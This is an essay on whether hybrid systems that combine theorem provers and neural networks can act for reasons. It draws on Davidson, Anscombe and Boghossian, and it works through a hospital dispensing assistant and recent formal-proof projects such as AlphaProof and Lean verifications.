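# Whether an AI system built from theorem provers and neural networks can act for reasons

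## What it is to act for a reason

Some computer systems reach their decisions partly by formal proof and partly by learned computation. A hospital assistant of this kind might use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training, to read patients' notes. It might use a theorem prover, a program that constructs or checks proofs by fixed rules, to work out which drugs the hospital's rules forbid. When the assistant withholds penicillin from a patient with an allergy, does it withhold the drug for that reason, or does it only produce the output that the reason favours?

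A human pharmacist who did the same would ordinarily count as acting for a reason. Philosophers disagree about what makes this true, and their answers imply different tests for other possible agents.

### Belief, desire and intention

Most theories of action start from a few kinds of mental state. The pharmacist believes that the patient is allergic, which means she takes it to be true. She wants the patient to recover, which may or may not happen. She also intends to withhold the drug, which is more than wanting to, since people want to do many things they don't intend to do.

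Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* gives the example of one person who hopes that snow is white and another who believes it without hoping it. Their attitudes differ but have the same content, the proposition that snow is white.

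An intention relates to the world differently from a belief. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the shopper's list includes butter but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he cannot correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in his record. An intention is like the shopper's list, and a belief is like the detective's record.

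Anscombe also distinguished three uses of the notion of intention: a person can do something intentionally, do it with a further intention, or intend to do something later. The last need not lead to any action. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers from 1963 onwards, Davidson (2001) describes someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never takes a step towards it. Davidson at first expected to explain this "pure" intending easily in terms of the other two uses, but he later found it the hardest of the three and came to think that the others depend on it.

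### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" covers several things, and many philosophers now split it three ways. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, or against it, whether or not anyone notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) takes an extreme case from Judith Thomson: through a freak coincidence, flipping the light switch when you get home will badly burn your neighbour. You could not have foreseen this, yet it seems to count heavily against touching the switch. (Some philosophers resist, and hold that a fact must lie within your reach before it can bear on what you ought to do.)

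A motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which someone acts. It can differ from the normative reason even when the person does the right thing. For example, a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for a Chancellor to introduce one, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

An explanatory reason is anything that explains why something happened, including causes the agent never considered. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, gives the example of missing a lecture through oversleeping. The oversleeping explains the absence, but the sleeper did not take it to favour missing the lecture. Someone who keeps oversleeping might, however, treat that fact as a reason to see a doctor and act on it. Sandis grants that robots' programming and surroundings provide explanatory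 reasons for what they do, but he leaves open whether a robot can act in the light of a consideration that it takes to favour its action. An explanation that cites such considerations is a reason explanation.

Motivating reasons can also be false. In *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, Alvarez (2008) mentions someone who eats more spinach because she needs iron. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples and her iron were normal, her iron level would give her no normative reason to eat more spinach. Her motivating reason would still be that she needs iron, although this would be false. It would still be true that she believes she needs iron, and that fact, which is distinct from both reasons, would explain her behaviour.

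Alvarez would call the false consideration only an "apparent reason", which is not a kind of reason. Others, including Jonathan Dancy, allow a false proposition to be a motivating reason, though this produces some odd sentences, such as "Her reason was that she needed iron, although she didn't." The wider usage is still convenient because it gives one name to whatever guided her, whether or not she needed iron.

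Philosophers have a more substantial dispute about whether a motivating reason is a state of mind or the content of one. Alvarez argues that it is the content. Suppose I give my cousin money because I believe he needs it for rent, and then find out that he wanted a plasma television. I have discovered that something false moved me. The falsehood was that he needed the money, not that I believed him, so I was moved by what I believed and not by my believing it. Dancy adds that good reasons are mostly facts about the world, so a theory on which only mental states can motivate seems to rule out acting for good reasons, which people plainly sometimes do. Defenders of the mental-state view reply that a state can correspond to a good reason without being identical with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes theirs as the minority view.

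The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a state of believing can explain an action while the content of the belief is what the agent takes to count in favour of it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry interprets the most influential theory of reasons as mental states as a theory of explanatory reasons.

### Davidson's causal account

That theory is Davidson's. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he argued that reasons for action are causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that many of his contemporaries were convinced at the time that such reasons could not be causes of anything.

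Davidson began with what he called a primary reason, which has two parts. The first is a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind. Pro attitudes include wants, moral principles, tastes, a sense of duty and passing whims. A person can have one without thinking the action worth doing, as a man might who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. The second part is a belief that the action in question is of that kind. For example, I flip a switch because I want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. An explanation usually needs to mention only one part, because the listener can supply the other.

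To this Davidson added that the primary reason causes the action. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, sets the result out as a set of conditions. A person does something for a reason only if there is some property F such that:

1. the person has a pro attitude towards actions that have F;
2. the person believes that this action has F;
3. the attitude and the belief together cause the person to do it.

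The third condition is needed because a person can meet the first two, and do what that reason favours, without acting for that reason. Suppose someone's favourite programme is about to start. She would like to see it, knows that she can do so by turning on the television, and turns it on. But she does it because she is lonely and wants some company in the room. Both considerations make her action sensible, so that cannot determine which one she acted on. Davidson proposed that the reason she acted on is the one that caused the action.

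Davidson's opponents held instead that a reason explains an action by placing it in a pattern. A driver's raised arm, for example, makes sense once we learn that he was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that the new description helps. But a driver might be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raise his arm for a different purpose, such as waving to a friend. Calling the movement signalling explains it only if we already assume that he raised his arm because of the turn, and that "because" is what we are trying to explain.

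As Speaks observes, the argument rests on the lack of any real alternative, so a good non-causal account of the "because" would undo it. The dissertation *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004) contends that the argument fails and that its structure is more complicated than most readers have supposed. Still, the distinction between having a reason and acting on it is hard to give up, and any rival account has to draw it somehow.

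Davidson also had to answer the objection that causes seem to need general laws, and there is no strict law that people with a given desire and belief will act on them. He replied that we often know a cause without knowing the law. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing which blows break which windows. He thought some law must cover the case, but it need not mention rocks and windows. Similarly, the laws behind human action need not mention beliefs and desires, and might use the terms of neurology, chemistry or physics instead. On this view, a belief can cause an action even if the only precise account of how it does so does not mention beliefs.

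### The climber

In 1963 Davidson already treated his conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", he gave an example that shows why. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens without his choosing to let go.

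The climber has a pro attitude and a matching belief, and together they cause exactly the behaviour they favour, so all three conditions hold. Yet he did not let go for a reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, meaning that the right states cause the right behaviour in the wrong way. His desire and belief made letting go look advantageous, but they caused him to let go only by frightening him. Another horrifying thought, unrelated to the advantages of letting go, could have had the same effect.

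The problem remains even if the belief and desire must first cause a desire or intention to let go, which then causes the movement. As Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, the climber could form the intention and be so shaken by it that he loses control of his hands before he can carry it out.

Keil distinguishes this kind of case from one in which the causal chain goes astray after the agent has acted. A gunman shoots at his enemy and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman shot intentionally, but he did not kill intentionally in the way he meant to. Requiring the killing to follow the agent's plan goes some way toward explaining this case. Keil objects that a mere mismatch with the plan cannot make a chain deviant, because events always depart a little from what we expect and plans leave out most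 of the detail.

Alvin Goldman proposed that beliefs and desires must cause action in a characteristic way, and that neurophysiologists can find out what that way is. Keil doubts that they could, because nothing in the climber's nervous system need be out of order. He compares such cases to the side effects of a drug, which are grouped together because nobody wanted them, not because they form a chemical kind. Speaks mentions a more promising idea, that in a simple bodily action the agent keeps guiding the movement. Unlike the climber, someone who lets out a rope on purpose can slow down or stop. But this idea helps only if we can say what guidance is without relying on the notion of acting intentionally.

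Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause actions. His 1978 paper "Intending" says only that they must do so "in the right way", and he called the resulting account incomplete and unsatisfactory.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe had approached intentional action differently. She held that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies: the sense in which an answer, if there is one, gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, who quotes this test in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social. It starts from an exchange between people rather than from causes inside one of them.

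The phrase "a certain sense" is important, and Anscombe spent many pages on it. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a question "Why?", but it gives a cause rather than a reason for acting. A person can also reject the question, by replying "I didn't know I was doing that" or by saying that the movement was involuntary. Someone who replies "For no particular reason" still accepts the question, because they allow that there could have been a reason and say that there was none.

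The test applies to actions under a description, because a person can know that he is doing something under one description and not under another. Anscombe's example is a man at a pump who is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, refilling a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. If we keep asking him "Why?", we learn that he is moving his arm to pump, pumping to refill the supply, and refilling it to poison them. Each answer redescribes the same action, and the last gives the intention with which he does the rest. He is also contracting certain muscles and perhaps tapping out a rhythm with the handle. If he has not noticed the rhythm, the question "Why are you tapping that out?" does not apply, and he is not tapping it out intentionally.

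An action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Philosophers call this acting under a description, and Davidson adopted the idea. In one of his examples, a man who wants to fly to England boards a plane marked "London", which is bound for London, Ontario. He intentionally boarded the plane marked "London" but did not intentionally board a plane to Ontario, even though both descriptions are of the same action. The question of whether an agent acted for a reason is therefore always incomplete without a description of what the agent did.

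For Anscombe, calling an action intentional does not report an extra feature that accompanies it. A man's answers to a series of "Why?" questions set out an order in what he is doing, even if he never went through them in his head. He normally knows what he is doing without watching himself. He cannot be doing one thing in order to bring about another while agreeing that the first will not bring it about. If he accepts that the pipe is broken and no water can reach the house, he can no longer say that he is pumping to fill its tank.

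Anscombe's test classifies the climber correctly. Asked "Why did you let go?", the climber would answer "I didn't mean to, my hands were shaking", which rejects the question instead of giving a reason. The test works less well for the woman and her television, because she could truthfully mention either the programme or her loneliness as something in favour of turning it on. If she names the programme when that wasn't her reason, Davidson can explain what makes her answer wrong, but Anscombe's test alone does not.

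People can be wrong about their own reasons. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes experiments in which people choosing among identical items tend to take the one on the right and then cite some superior quality in it, unaware that its position influenced them. These results suggest that a person's ready explanation of a choice is weak evidence of what caused it. They do not show that nobody knows their own reasons, since position might have made the item seem better, and the person might still have acted on that apparent quality. Anscombe asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. If the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, his words matter to what he intended, but we may still doubt them.

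There is one more strand in Anscombe, which many causal theorists share. If someone wants a thing, we can go on asking what he wants it for until he tells us what is desirable about it. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on radios out of a brute disposition to do so. He sees nothing to be said for it: he does not want to hear music or news. He seems not to be acting for a reason, however reliably the disposition works. On this view an agent must take the consideration as a reason, and not merely respond to it. (A parallel demand on reasoning, the taking condition, requires someone who infers to take the premises to support the conclusion.)

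Philosophers disagree about what taking a consideration as a reason involves. Some think it is a belief that the consideration favours the action, and others think it is closer to perception, in which the action looks worth doing. The first, more demanding view is hard to apply to animals and small children, who seem to act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions, though they cannot express them.

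### What the theories ask of an agent

Together, the theories set five conditions that the pharmacist who withholds the penicillin must meet to count as acting for a reason, though few philosophers require all five. Some set a condition weaker than most of these. On Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, for example, it is enough that we can predict her behaviour well by treating her as having beliefs and desires.

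- Representation: she must have some state with the content that the patient is allergic. Almost everyone asks for this, and some ask that she know it, so that a lucky guess would not do.
- A causal role: that state must help to bring about her withholding the drug. Davidson requires this, and Anscombe's test does not.
- The right causal route: the thought of the allergy must not work by flustering her so badly that she drops the bottle. Causal theorists need this condition, and have not agreed on how to state it.
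- Taking something as a reason: the allergy must strike her as counting against giving the drug. Davidson asks only that she see something to be said for what she does; others want a belief about reasons.
- Being answerable: the question "Why?" must apply to what she did, and her answer must be open to challenge. If a colleague shows her that the allergy belongs to another patient, she cannot go on giving it as her reason and leave everything else as it was.

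## How a theorem prover and a neural network produce a decision together

The pharmacist who withholds the penicillin remembers the allergy, applies the hospital's rules and reaches for a different bottle. The hospital assistant divides these jobs among three programs: a neural network finds the allergy in the notes, a theorem prover works out what the rules forbid, and a third program runs the drug cabinet. Any system in which a neural network and a theorem prover both contribute to the output is a hybrid system. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) gives the example of a language model whose outputs a proof assistant checks. Other hybrid systems divide the work differently, and the division affects what could count as the system's reason.

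### Proving a small theorem

Theorem provers are among the oldest AI programs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built one, the Logic Theory Machine, in the 1950s. *Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) lists a formal proof of the four colour theorem and safety proofs for an aircraft collision-avoidance system among the later achievements of this tradition.

A prover starts with a goal (the statement to prove) and premises (statements it may use without proving them). It also has rules of inference, each of which permits a step from statements of one shape to a statement of another. Modus ponens, for example, permits the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Because the rules depend only on shape, a prover can apply them without any information about what A and B mean.

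Platzer's example concerns a road. The premises are that the road is wet if it is raining, and that the road is not wet. The goal is to prove that it is not raining. Written out in full, the proof has six lines:

1. If it is raining, the road is wet. (Premise)
2. The road is not wet. (Premise)
3. Suppose that it is raining. (Supposition)
4. The road is wet. (From 1 and 3, by modus ponens)
5. The road is wet and the road is not wet. (From 4 and 2)
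6. It is not raining. (From 3 to 5: a supposition that leads to a contradiction is false)

A prover can find these lines by working backwards from the goal. The goal has the form "not A", and one way to prove it is to suppose A and look for a contradiction. The second premise is that the road is not wet, so a proof that it is wet would supply the contradiction. By the first premise, the road is wet if it is raining, and the prover has supposed that it is raining. The prover has almost no choices to make in this example, but with ten possible moves at each of twenty steps, there would be 10²⁰ sequences to try, and most would not produce a proof. Provers therefore need some way of deciding what to try first.

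Checking a finished proof is far easier. The checker only has to confirm that each line is a premise or a supposition, or follows from earlier lines by a rule. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the road theorem and its proof take two lines:

```
theorem not_raining (rain wet : Prop) (h1 : rain → wet) (h2 : ¬wet) : ¬rain :=
  fun r => h2 (h1 r)
```

The first line names the premises h1 and h2 and states the goal. The second line is the proof. It takes a supposed proof r that it is raining, applies h1 to get a proof that the road is wet, and applies h2 to get a contradiction. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks the proof. The check is the same whether the second line came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

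Lean users also share a large library of proved results, Mathlib, so a new proof rarely starts from nothing. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants formalised the prime number theorem. Mathematicians first proved the theorem in 1896, but later researchers can reuse the smaller results that the participants proved along the way. A user who lacks a proof of some step can write "sorry" in its place and continue, though everything that relies on that step is then conditional on it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that this lets mathematicians formalise results that depend on an unproved conjecture.

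A successful check establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended or that the premises are true. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes how language models wrote a formal proof of a result in quantum complexity theory. The kernel could not check whether the formal theorem matched the informal one, so the team and an author of the original paper reviewed the statement and its definitions themselves. The road proof is valid whatever the weather, so someone or something still has to look at the road to check the premises, and Platzer would give that job to a neural network.

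### Turning a note into a number

A neural network consists of units, each of which takes on a number, its activation, for a given input. The units form layers, and each layer's activations determine those of the next. In the basic kind of network, Platzer writes the step from layer n to the next as

x⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = f(A x⁽ⁿ⁾ + b)

where x⁽ⁿ⁾ is the list of activations in layer n, A is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and f is a fixed function that bends the result, so that the network can do more than add things up.

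Suppose a network has one output unit and three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the note mentions a rash, whether it mentions a penicillin, and whether the rash followed the drug. The weights are 1.5, 1.0 and 4.0, and the offset is −3.0. For a note that says "rash after amoxicillin", all three inputs are 1, so the sum is 1.5 + 1.0 + 4.0 − 3.0 = 3.5. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the sum, converts this to a score of 0.97. If the rash had come before the drug, the sum would be −0.5 and the score 0.38.

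The network gets weights like these through training, which begins with arbitrary weights and a stack of notes that pharmacists have already labelled. Suppose the network gives 0.60 to a note whose correct label is 1. The error is 0.40, and the training program raises each weight whose input was 1 by a small fraction of that error, say a tenth (0.04). If the correct label had been 0, the program would have lowered those weights by 0.06. In a network with many layers, a method called backpropagation works back from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. After many thousands of notes, the scores usually come close to the labels.

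It is easy to say what each weight in the invented network is for. A real language model starts from text rather than three well-defined questions, and it may have a trillion weights. Platzer remarks that it would be hard to say what a weight from the middle of such a network means.

Good scores on the training notes also do not show what the network has learned to detect. Platzer imagines a set of photographs in which every rainy scene was taken at night and every dry one by day. A network trained on them could label them all correctly by detecting darkness. Similarly, if most of the allergic patients in the training notes came from one clinic, the hospital's network might partly be scoring that clinic's way of writing notes, and its output of 0.97 would look the same. Researchers can sometimes distinguish these cases by inspecting the network.

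### A network proposes steps and a prover tests them

A theorem prover takes only valid steps, but there can be too many for it to search through. In one arrangement, a neural network suggests promising steps and the prover rejects any that are invalid, since the network makes mistakes. The best-known early example is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025.

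AlphaProof needed many formal problems to practise on, and people had written very few. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the company trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about one million ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the *Nature* paper, puts the number of formal statements at 80 million, which is possible because one problem can have many formal versions. A wrong translation did little harm at this stage because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

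Given a formal statement, AlphaProof searched through possible proof steps in Lean. A language model suggested steps, and a proof counted only if Lean verified it. The model was then trained on each verified proof, which made it better at harder problems. AlphaProof learned using AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes the choices that led to a good result, in this case a proof that Lean accepted, more likely next time.

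In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried the system on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. People translated the six problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants had solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. During that time AlphaProof kept training on its own variations of the contest problems.

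Later systems have applied the same alternation between suggestion and checking to research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A simpler agent, which alternated between a language model writing proofs and Lean checking them, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest.

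The prover affects the process long before the proof is complete. Its verdicts determine which lines of search stay open and, through training, change what the network will suggest later. But a step is in the proof both because it follows from earlier lines and because the network ranked it highly, and the finished proof records only the first reason. The second need not involve validity, because training rewards the network for steps that Lean accepts, whatever made the network rank them highly.

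### A model writes the argument and a prover checks it afterwards

In another arrangement, a model first works out an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and the prover is used at the end. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, followed this order. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down by developing a singularity in finite time. An internal OpenAI system proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a version in Lean.

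According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the system's agents reached their solution on 5 September 2026, about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. Another model, GPT‑6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the solution into Lean and verifying it.

The agents settled on their answer before the Lean proof was complete, so the completed proof cannot have led them to it. Similarly, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, long before the theorem was proved in Lean. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Kevin Buzzard began a large project in 2024 to put a proof into Lean, and in 2026 the AI model Claude completed it in eleven days, with about fourteen million lines of code. That code cannot explain why Wiles believed the theorem. A late check can still affect what happens next, for example by stopping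 a faulty proof from being released, but it does so by filtering a decision that something else has already produced.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much such a filter can establish. Levent Alpöge released the proof in November 2026, written directly as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as a prose argument to be checked later. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified within about a day that the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the individual tests. All 175,187 modules compiled, the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independently written kernels accepted it.

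None of these tests requires anyone to understand the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of them. One of the certified results was the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. A proof can therefore guarantee a conclusion without anyone following it, so it is doubtful that a proof's existence is enough for a person or system to have it as a reason.

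### The dispensing case

The hospital assistant combines the parts more simply than either of these, because its network supplies a premise instead of a proof. Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient with a chest infection, and the patient's old notes include the line "rash after amoxicillin". The network processes the notes and gives the statement "this patient is allergic to penicillins" a score of 0.97.

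The designers have decided that any finding with a score of at least 0.90 becomes a premise. They have also made the prover take up the findings in order of score, so that it tries the rules about allergies before those about, say, poor kidney function, which the network has scored at 0.92. The prover then produces this derivation:

1. The patient is allergic to penicillins. (Premise, from the network)
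2. Amoxicillin is a penicillin. (Premise, from the hospital's table of drugs)
3. For any patient, any drug and any class of drugs: if the patient is allergic to the class and the drug belongs to it, the rules forbid the drug for that patient. (Premise, from the hospital's rules)
4. If this patient is allergic to penicillins and amoxicillin is a penicillin, the rules forbid amoxicillin for this patient. (From 3, by putting in the particular patient, drug and class)
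5. The patient is allergic to penicillins and amoxicillin is a penicillin. (From 1 and 2)
6. The rules forbid amoxicillin for this patient. (From 4 and 5, by modus ponens)

The control program strikes amoxicillin off and moves to the next drug on the hospital's list for chest infections, azithromycin, which is not a penicillin. The prover finds no rule against it, and the cabinet dispenses it. (A real hospital would need rules with exceptions, for instance when no other drug will work, and some artificial agents use default rules to handle these.)

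Line 1 omits the score of 0.97, so the prover treats the allergy as being as certain as the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin, although a rash can have other causes and the network might be wrong. Engineers could keep the uncertainty instead. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) mention a system in which a neural network replaces one node in a chain of probabilistic reasoning. If the hospital used such a design and treated 0.97 as a probability and everything else as certain, the conclusion in line 6 would be that the rules forbid amoxicillin with probability 0.97. Another part of the system would then have to decide whether that was high enough.

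Someone who asks why the assistant withheld the amoxicillin could be pointing to any of five things:

- The patient's allergy. This is a fact about the patient's body, and it is what makes withholding the drug a good idea. If the note had strayed in from another patient's file, there would be no such fact, but the assistant would do the same.
- The network's representation of the allergy. This is whatever pattern of activations stands for the allergy, together with the statement in line 1 that results from it. It is present even if the patient has no allergy. If the network has only learned to recognise one clinic's notes, though, it may not represent an allergy at all.
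- The rule in line 3. Without it, the prover could do nothing with the allergy. A pharmacist might cite either one, depending on what her listener already knew.
- The proof. It connects the allergy and the rule to the conclusion. A different proof could have led to the same output, for example one based on a doctor's instruction never to give this patient amoxicillin.
- The score. At 0.95 the premises, the proof and the output would have been the same. At 0.85 the allergy would not have become a premise, and the assistant might have dispensed the amoxicillin.

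Some of these answers can be true together. The allergy, if it is real, is a normative reason whatever the machine does. The score helps explain the output, but it seems to do so only in the way that oversleeping explains a missed lecture, since a number inside a computer does not itself make amoxicillin dangerous. A pharmacist who saw the score could treat it as evidence of an allergy, and so as a reason to be careful, but the assistant only compares it with other numbers. The representation, the rule and the proof are harder to classify, because each might be part of a motivating reason, if the assistant has one.

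The arrangement of the parts also matters. A second assistant might have a language model pick azithromycin directly, perhaps because doctors at this hospital often prescribe it, and use the prover only to confirm afterwards that the rules allow it. The patient would receive the same drug, and the prover could still write out the same six lines about amoxicillin, but those lines would have played no part in the choice. Similarly, a pharmacist might pick up azithromycin out of habit and then find that the patient's allergy would have ruled out amoxicillin anyway. On Davidson's account, she had a reason to avoid amoxicillin but did not choose azithromycin for that reason.

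### From a proved statement to an action

Even in the first assistant, the proof ends with a statement, which cannot open a drawer by itself. If an engineer unplugged the cabinet, the prover would still derive line 6, but the patient would get nothing. If she wired the cabinet to dispense exactly the drugs the prover had shown to be forbidden, the patient would get amoxicillin. The proof would be the same in both cases, and still correct.

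Adding premises does not help. Suppose the designers add that the assistant must not dispense any drug the rules forbid. The prover can then derive that the assistant must not dispense amoxicillin, but this is just another statement, and it would still be true if the assistant dispensed the drug. The designers could also add that the assistant never does what it must not do. The prover would then derive that the assistant will not dispense amoxicillin, but this is a prediction, and it would be false if the cabinet were wired backwards.

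The control program connects the proof to the decision through an instruction to skip a drug if the prover returns a proof that the rules forbid it. This instruction is neither true nor false, and it is not a line of the proof. Engineers who use proofs to make machines safe have to build something similar. Platzer surveys work that combines learned controllers for vehicles with theorem proving, some of which draws on a technique called shielding. In shielding, a monitor compares the controller's next action with conditions that a proof has shown to be safe, and it intervenes when they do not match. The monitor is separate from the proof, which would be valid without it.

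Line 6 also leaves a gap, because it counts against amoxicillin but does not favour any other drug. The assistant went on to azithromycin because the prover found no proof that the rules forbid it, but a prover can miss a proof that exists, for instance because it runs out of time. If the control program treats every such failure as permission, it could allow a dangerous drug. A more cautious designer would require a proof that the rules permit the drug, though neither policy follows from the six lines.

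Even a proof that azithromycin was permitted would not explain why the assistant chose it, since the rules might permit a dozen drugs. The assistant dispensed azithromycin because it came next on the list. The allergy is therefore part of the explanation for why the assistant withheld amoxicillin, but not for why it dispensed azithromycin, although it did both with one movement of the drawer.

People can also reach a conclusion and fail to act on it. A pharmacist can conclude that she must not hand over a drug, then hand it over because a customer pressures her. When things go well, her conclusion leads her to intend to withhold the drug, and she acts on that intention. In the assistant, an instruction that an engineer wrote before the patient arrived connects the conclusion to the action.

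## Whether following a proof amounts to inferring

Before the pharmacist withholds the amoxicillin, she concludes from the patient's allergy that the rules forbid giving it. The hospital assistant's prover derives the same conclusion. If the prover infers that conclusion, the assistant comes close to having a reason, because inferring q from p seems to mean believing q for the reason that p. If the prover only produces a string of symbols, the proof may explain what the assistant does without being the assistant's reason for doing it.

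*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) distinguishes inferences from arguments. An argument is a set of propositions, one of which is the conclusion, and it can exist without anyone reading it. An inference is a movement of thought from some beliefs to others. A finished proof is therefore an argument, but it remains an open question whether a computer that constructs one is making an inference.

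### Carroll's regress

It is tempting to think that a reasoner needs only premises, including one that says the conclusion follows from the others. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, shows what goes wrong. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a step from Euclid, which has two premises (A and B) and a conclusion (Z):

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
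- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise challenges Achilles to make it accept Z:

1. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, because it does not yet accept C: if A and B are true, Z must be true.
2. Achilles asks it to accept C. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles adds C to the list in his notebook.
3. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but it still does not accept Z. For that, it says, it would also have to accept D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.
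4. Achilles adds D, and the Tortoise asks for E, which says that Z must be true if A, B, C and D are.

Months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and still has not accepted the conclusion, Z. Achilles went wrong at step 2, when he treated a rule for inferring a conclusion from premises as another premise. However many premises he adds, the Tortoise still has to infer Z from them.

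A prover does not get stuck in this way. Suppose its list contains "p" and "if p then q". Modus ponens is a piece of code, separate from the list, that looks for two entries of those shapes and adds "q". An engineer could put the prover in the Tortoise's position by deleting that code and adding the sentence "if p, and if p then q, then q" to the list. The sentence is true, but the prover would never derive anything from it. Logicians have designed systems with modus ponens as their only rule, but a system with no rules could prove nothing beyond its premises.

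The prover can apply its rules without a premise that states them, but this does not yet make it a reasoner. A row of dominoes also falls from first to last without a premise about how dominoes fall. Carroll's regress shows that reasoning cannot consist only of accepting statements, because something must also move the reasoner from some statements to others. One could conclude that the prover infers because its rules move it in this way, or that inferring requires something that provers and dominoes both lack.

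### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, proposes the taking condition: a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that.

Boghossian's main example is a habitually depressed man. Whenever this man thinks that he is having fun, the thought makes him think of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second directly, not through something like the climber's loss of nerve, but he has not inferred the second from the first, because he does not take his own fun to be evidence of suffering. Boghossian adds that reasoning is something a person does to work out what her beliefs support, whereas the depressed man's second thought just happens to him.

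The condition also explains how a scientist's reasoning can differ from a mathematician's. The scientist takes the premises to make the conclusion likely, while the mathematician takes them to guarantee it. So if a critic points out that the premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it, only the mathematician needs to worry.

Boghossian's last piece of evidence is an inference that seems impossible. Nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, even though the step would not lead from truth to falsehood. An ordinary person cannot take the axioms to support the theorem without going through a proof. A prover could not take this step either, but only because none of its rules permits it. If an engineer added such a rule, the prover would derive the theorem from the axioms in one line. The prover does not seem to have whatever stops a person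 from making this inference.

It is much harder to say what taking is. It might be a belief that one's premises justify one's conclusion, but a child who may have no idea of a premise or a justification can still seem to reason. For example, a child playing hide-and-seek can notice a friend's bicycle against a tree, think that the friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and conclude that he must be behind the hedge.

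A simpler belief would be that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. A child could believe that, but it is the proposition C in Carroll's regress. If it counts as another premise, the regress starts again. If it is only a background belief, we need to explain how it differs from a premise. The natural answer is that the conclusion is based on the premises and not on the background belief, but the account was supposed to explain what it is to base one belief on another.

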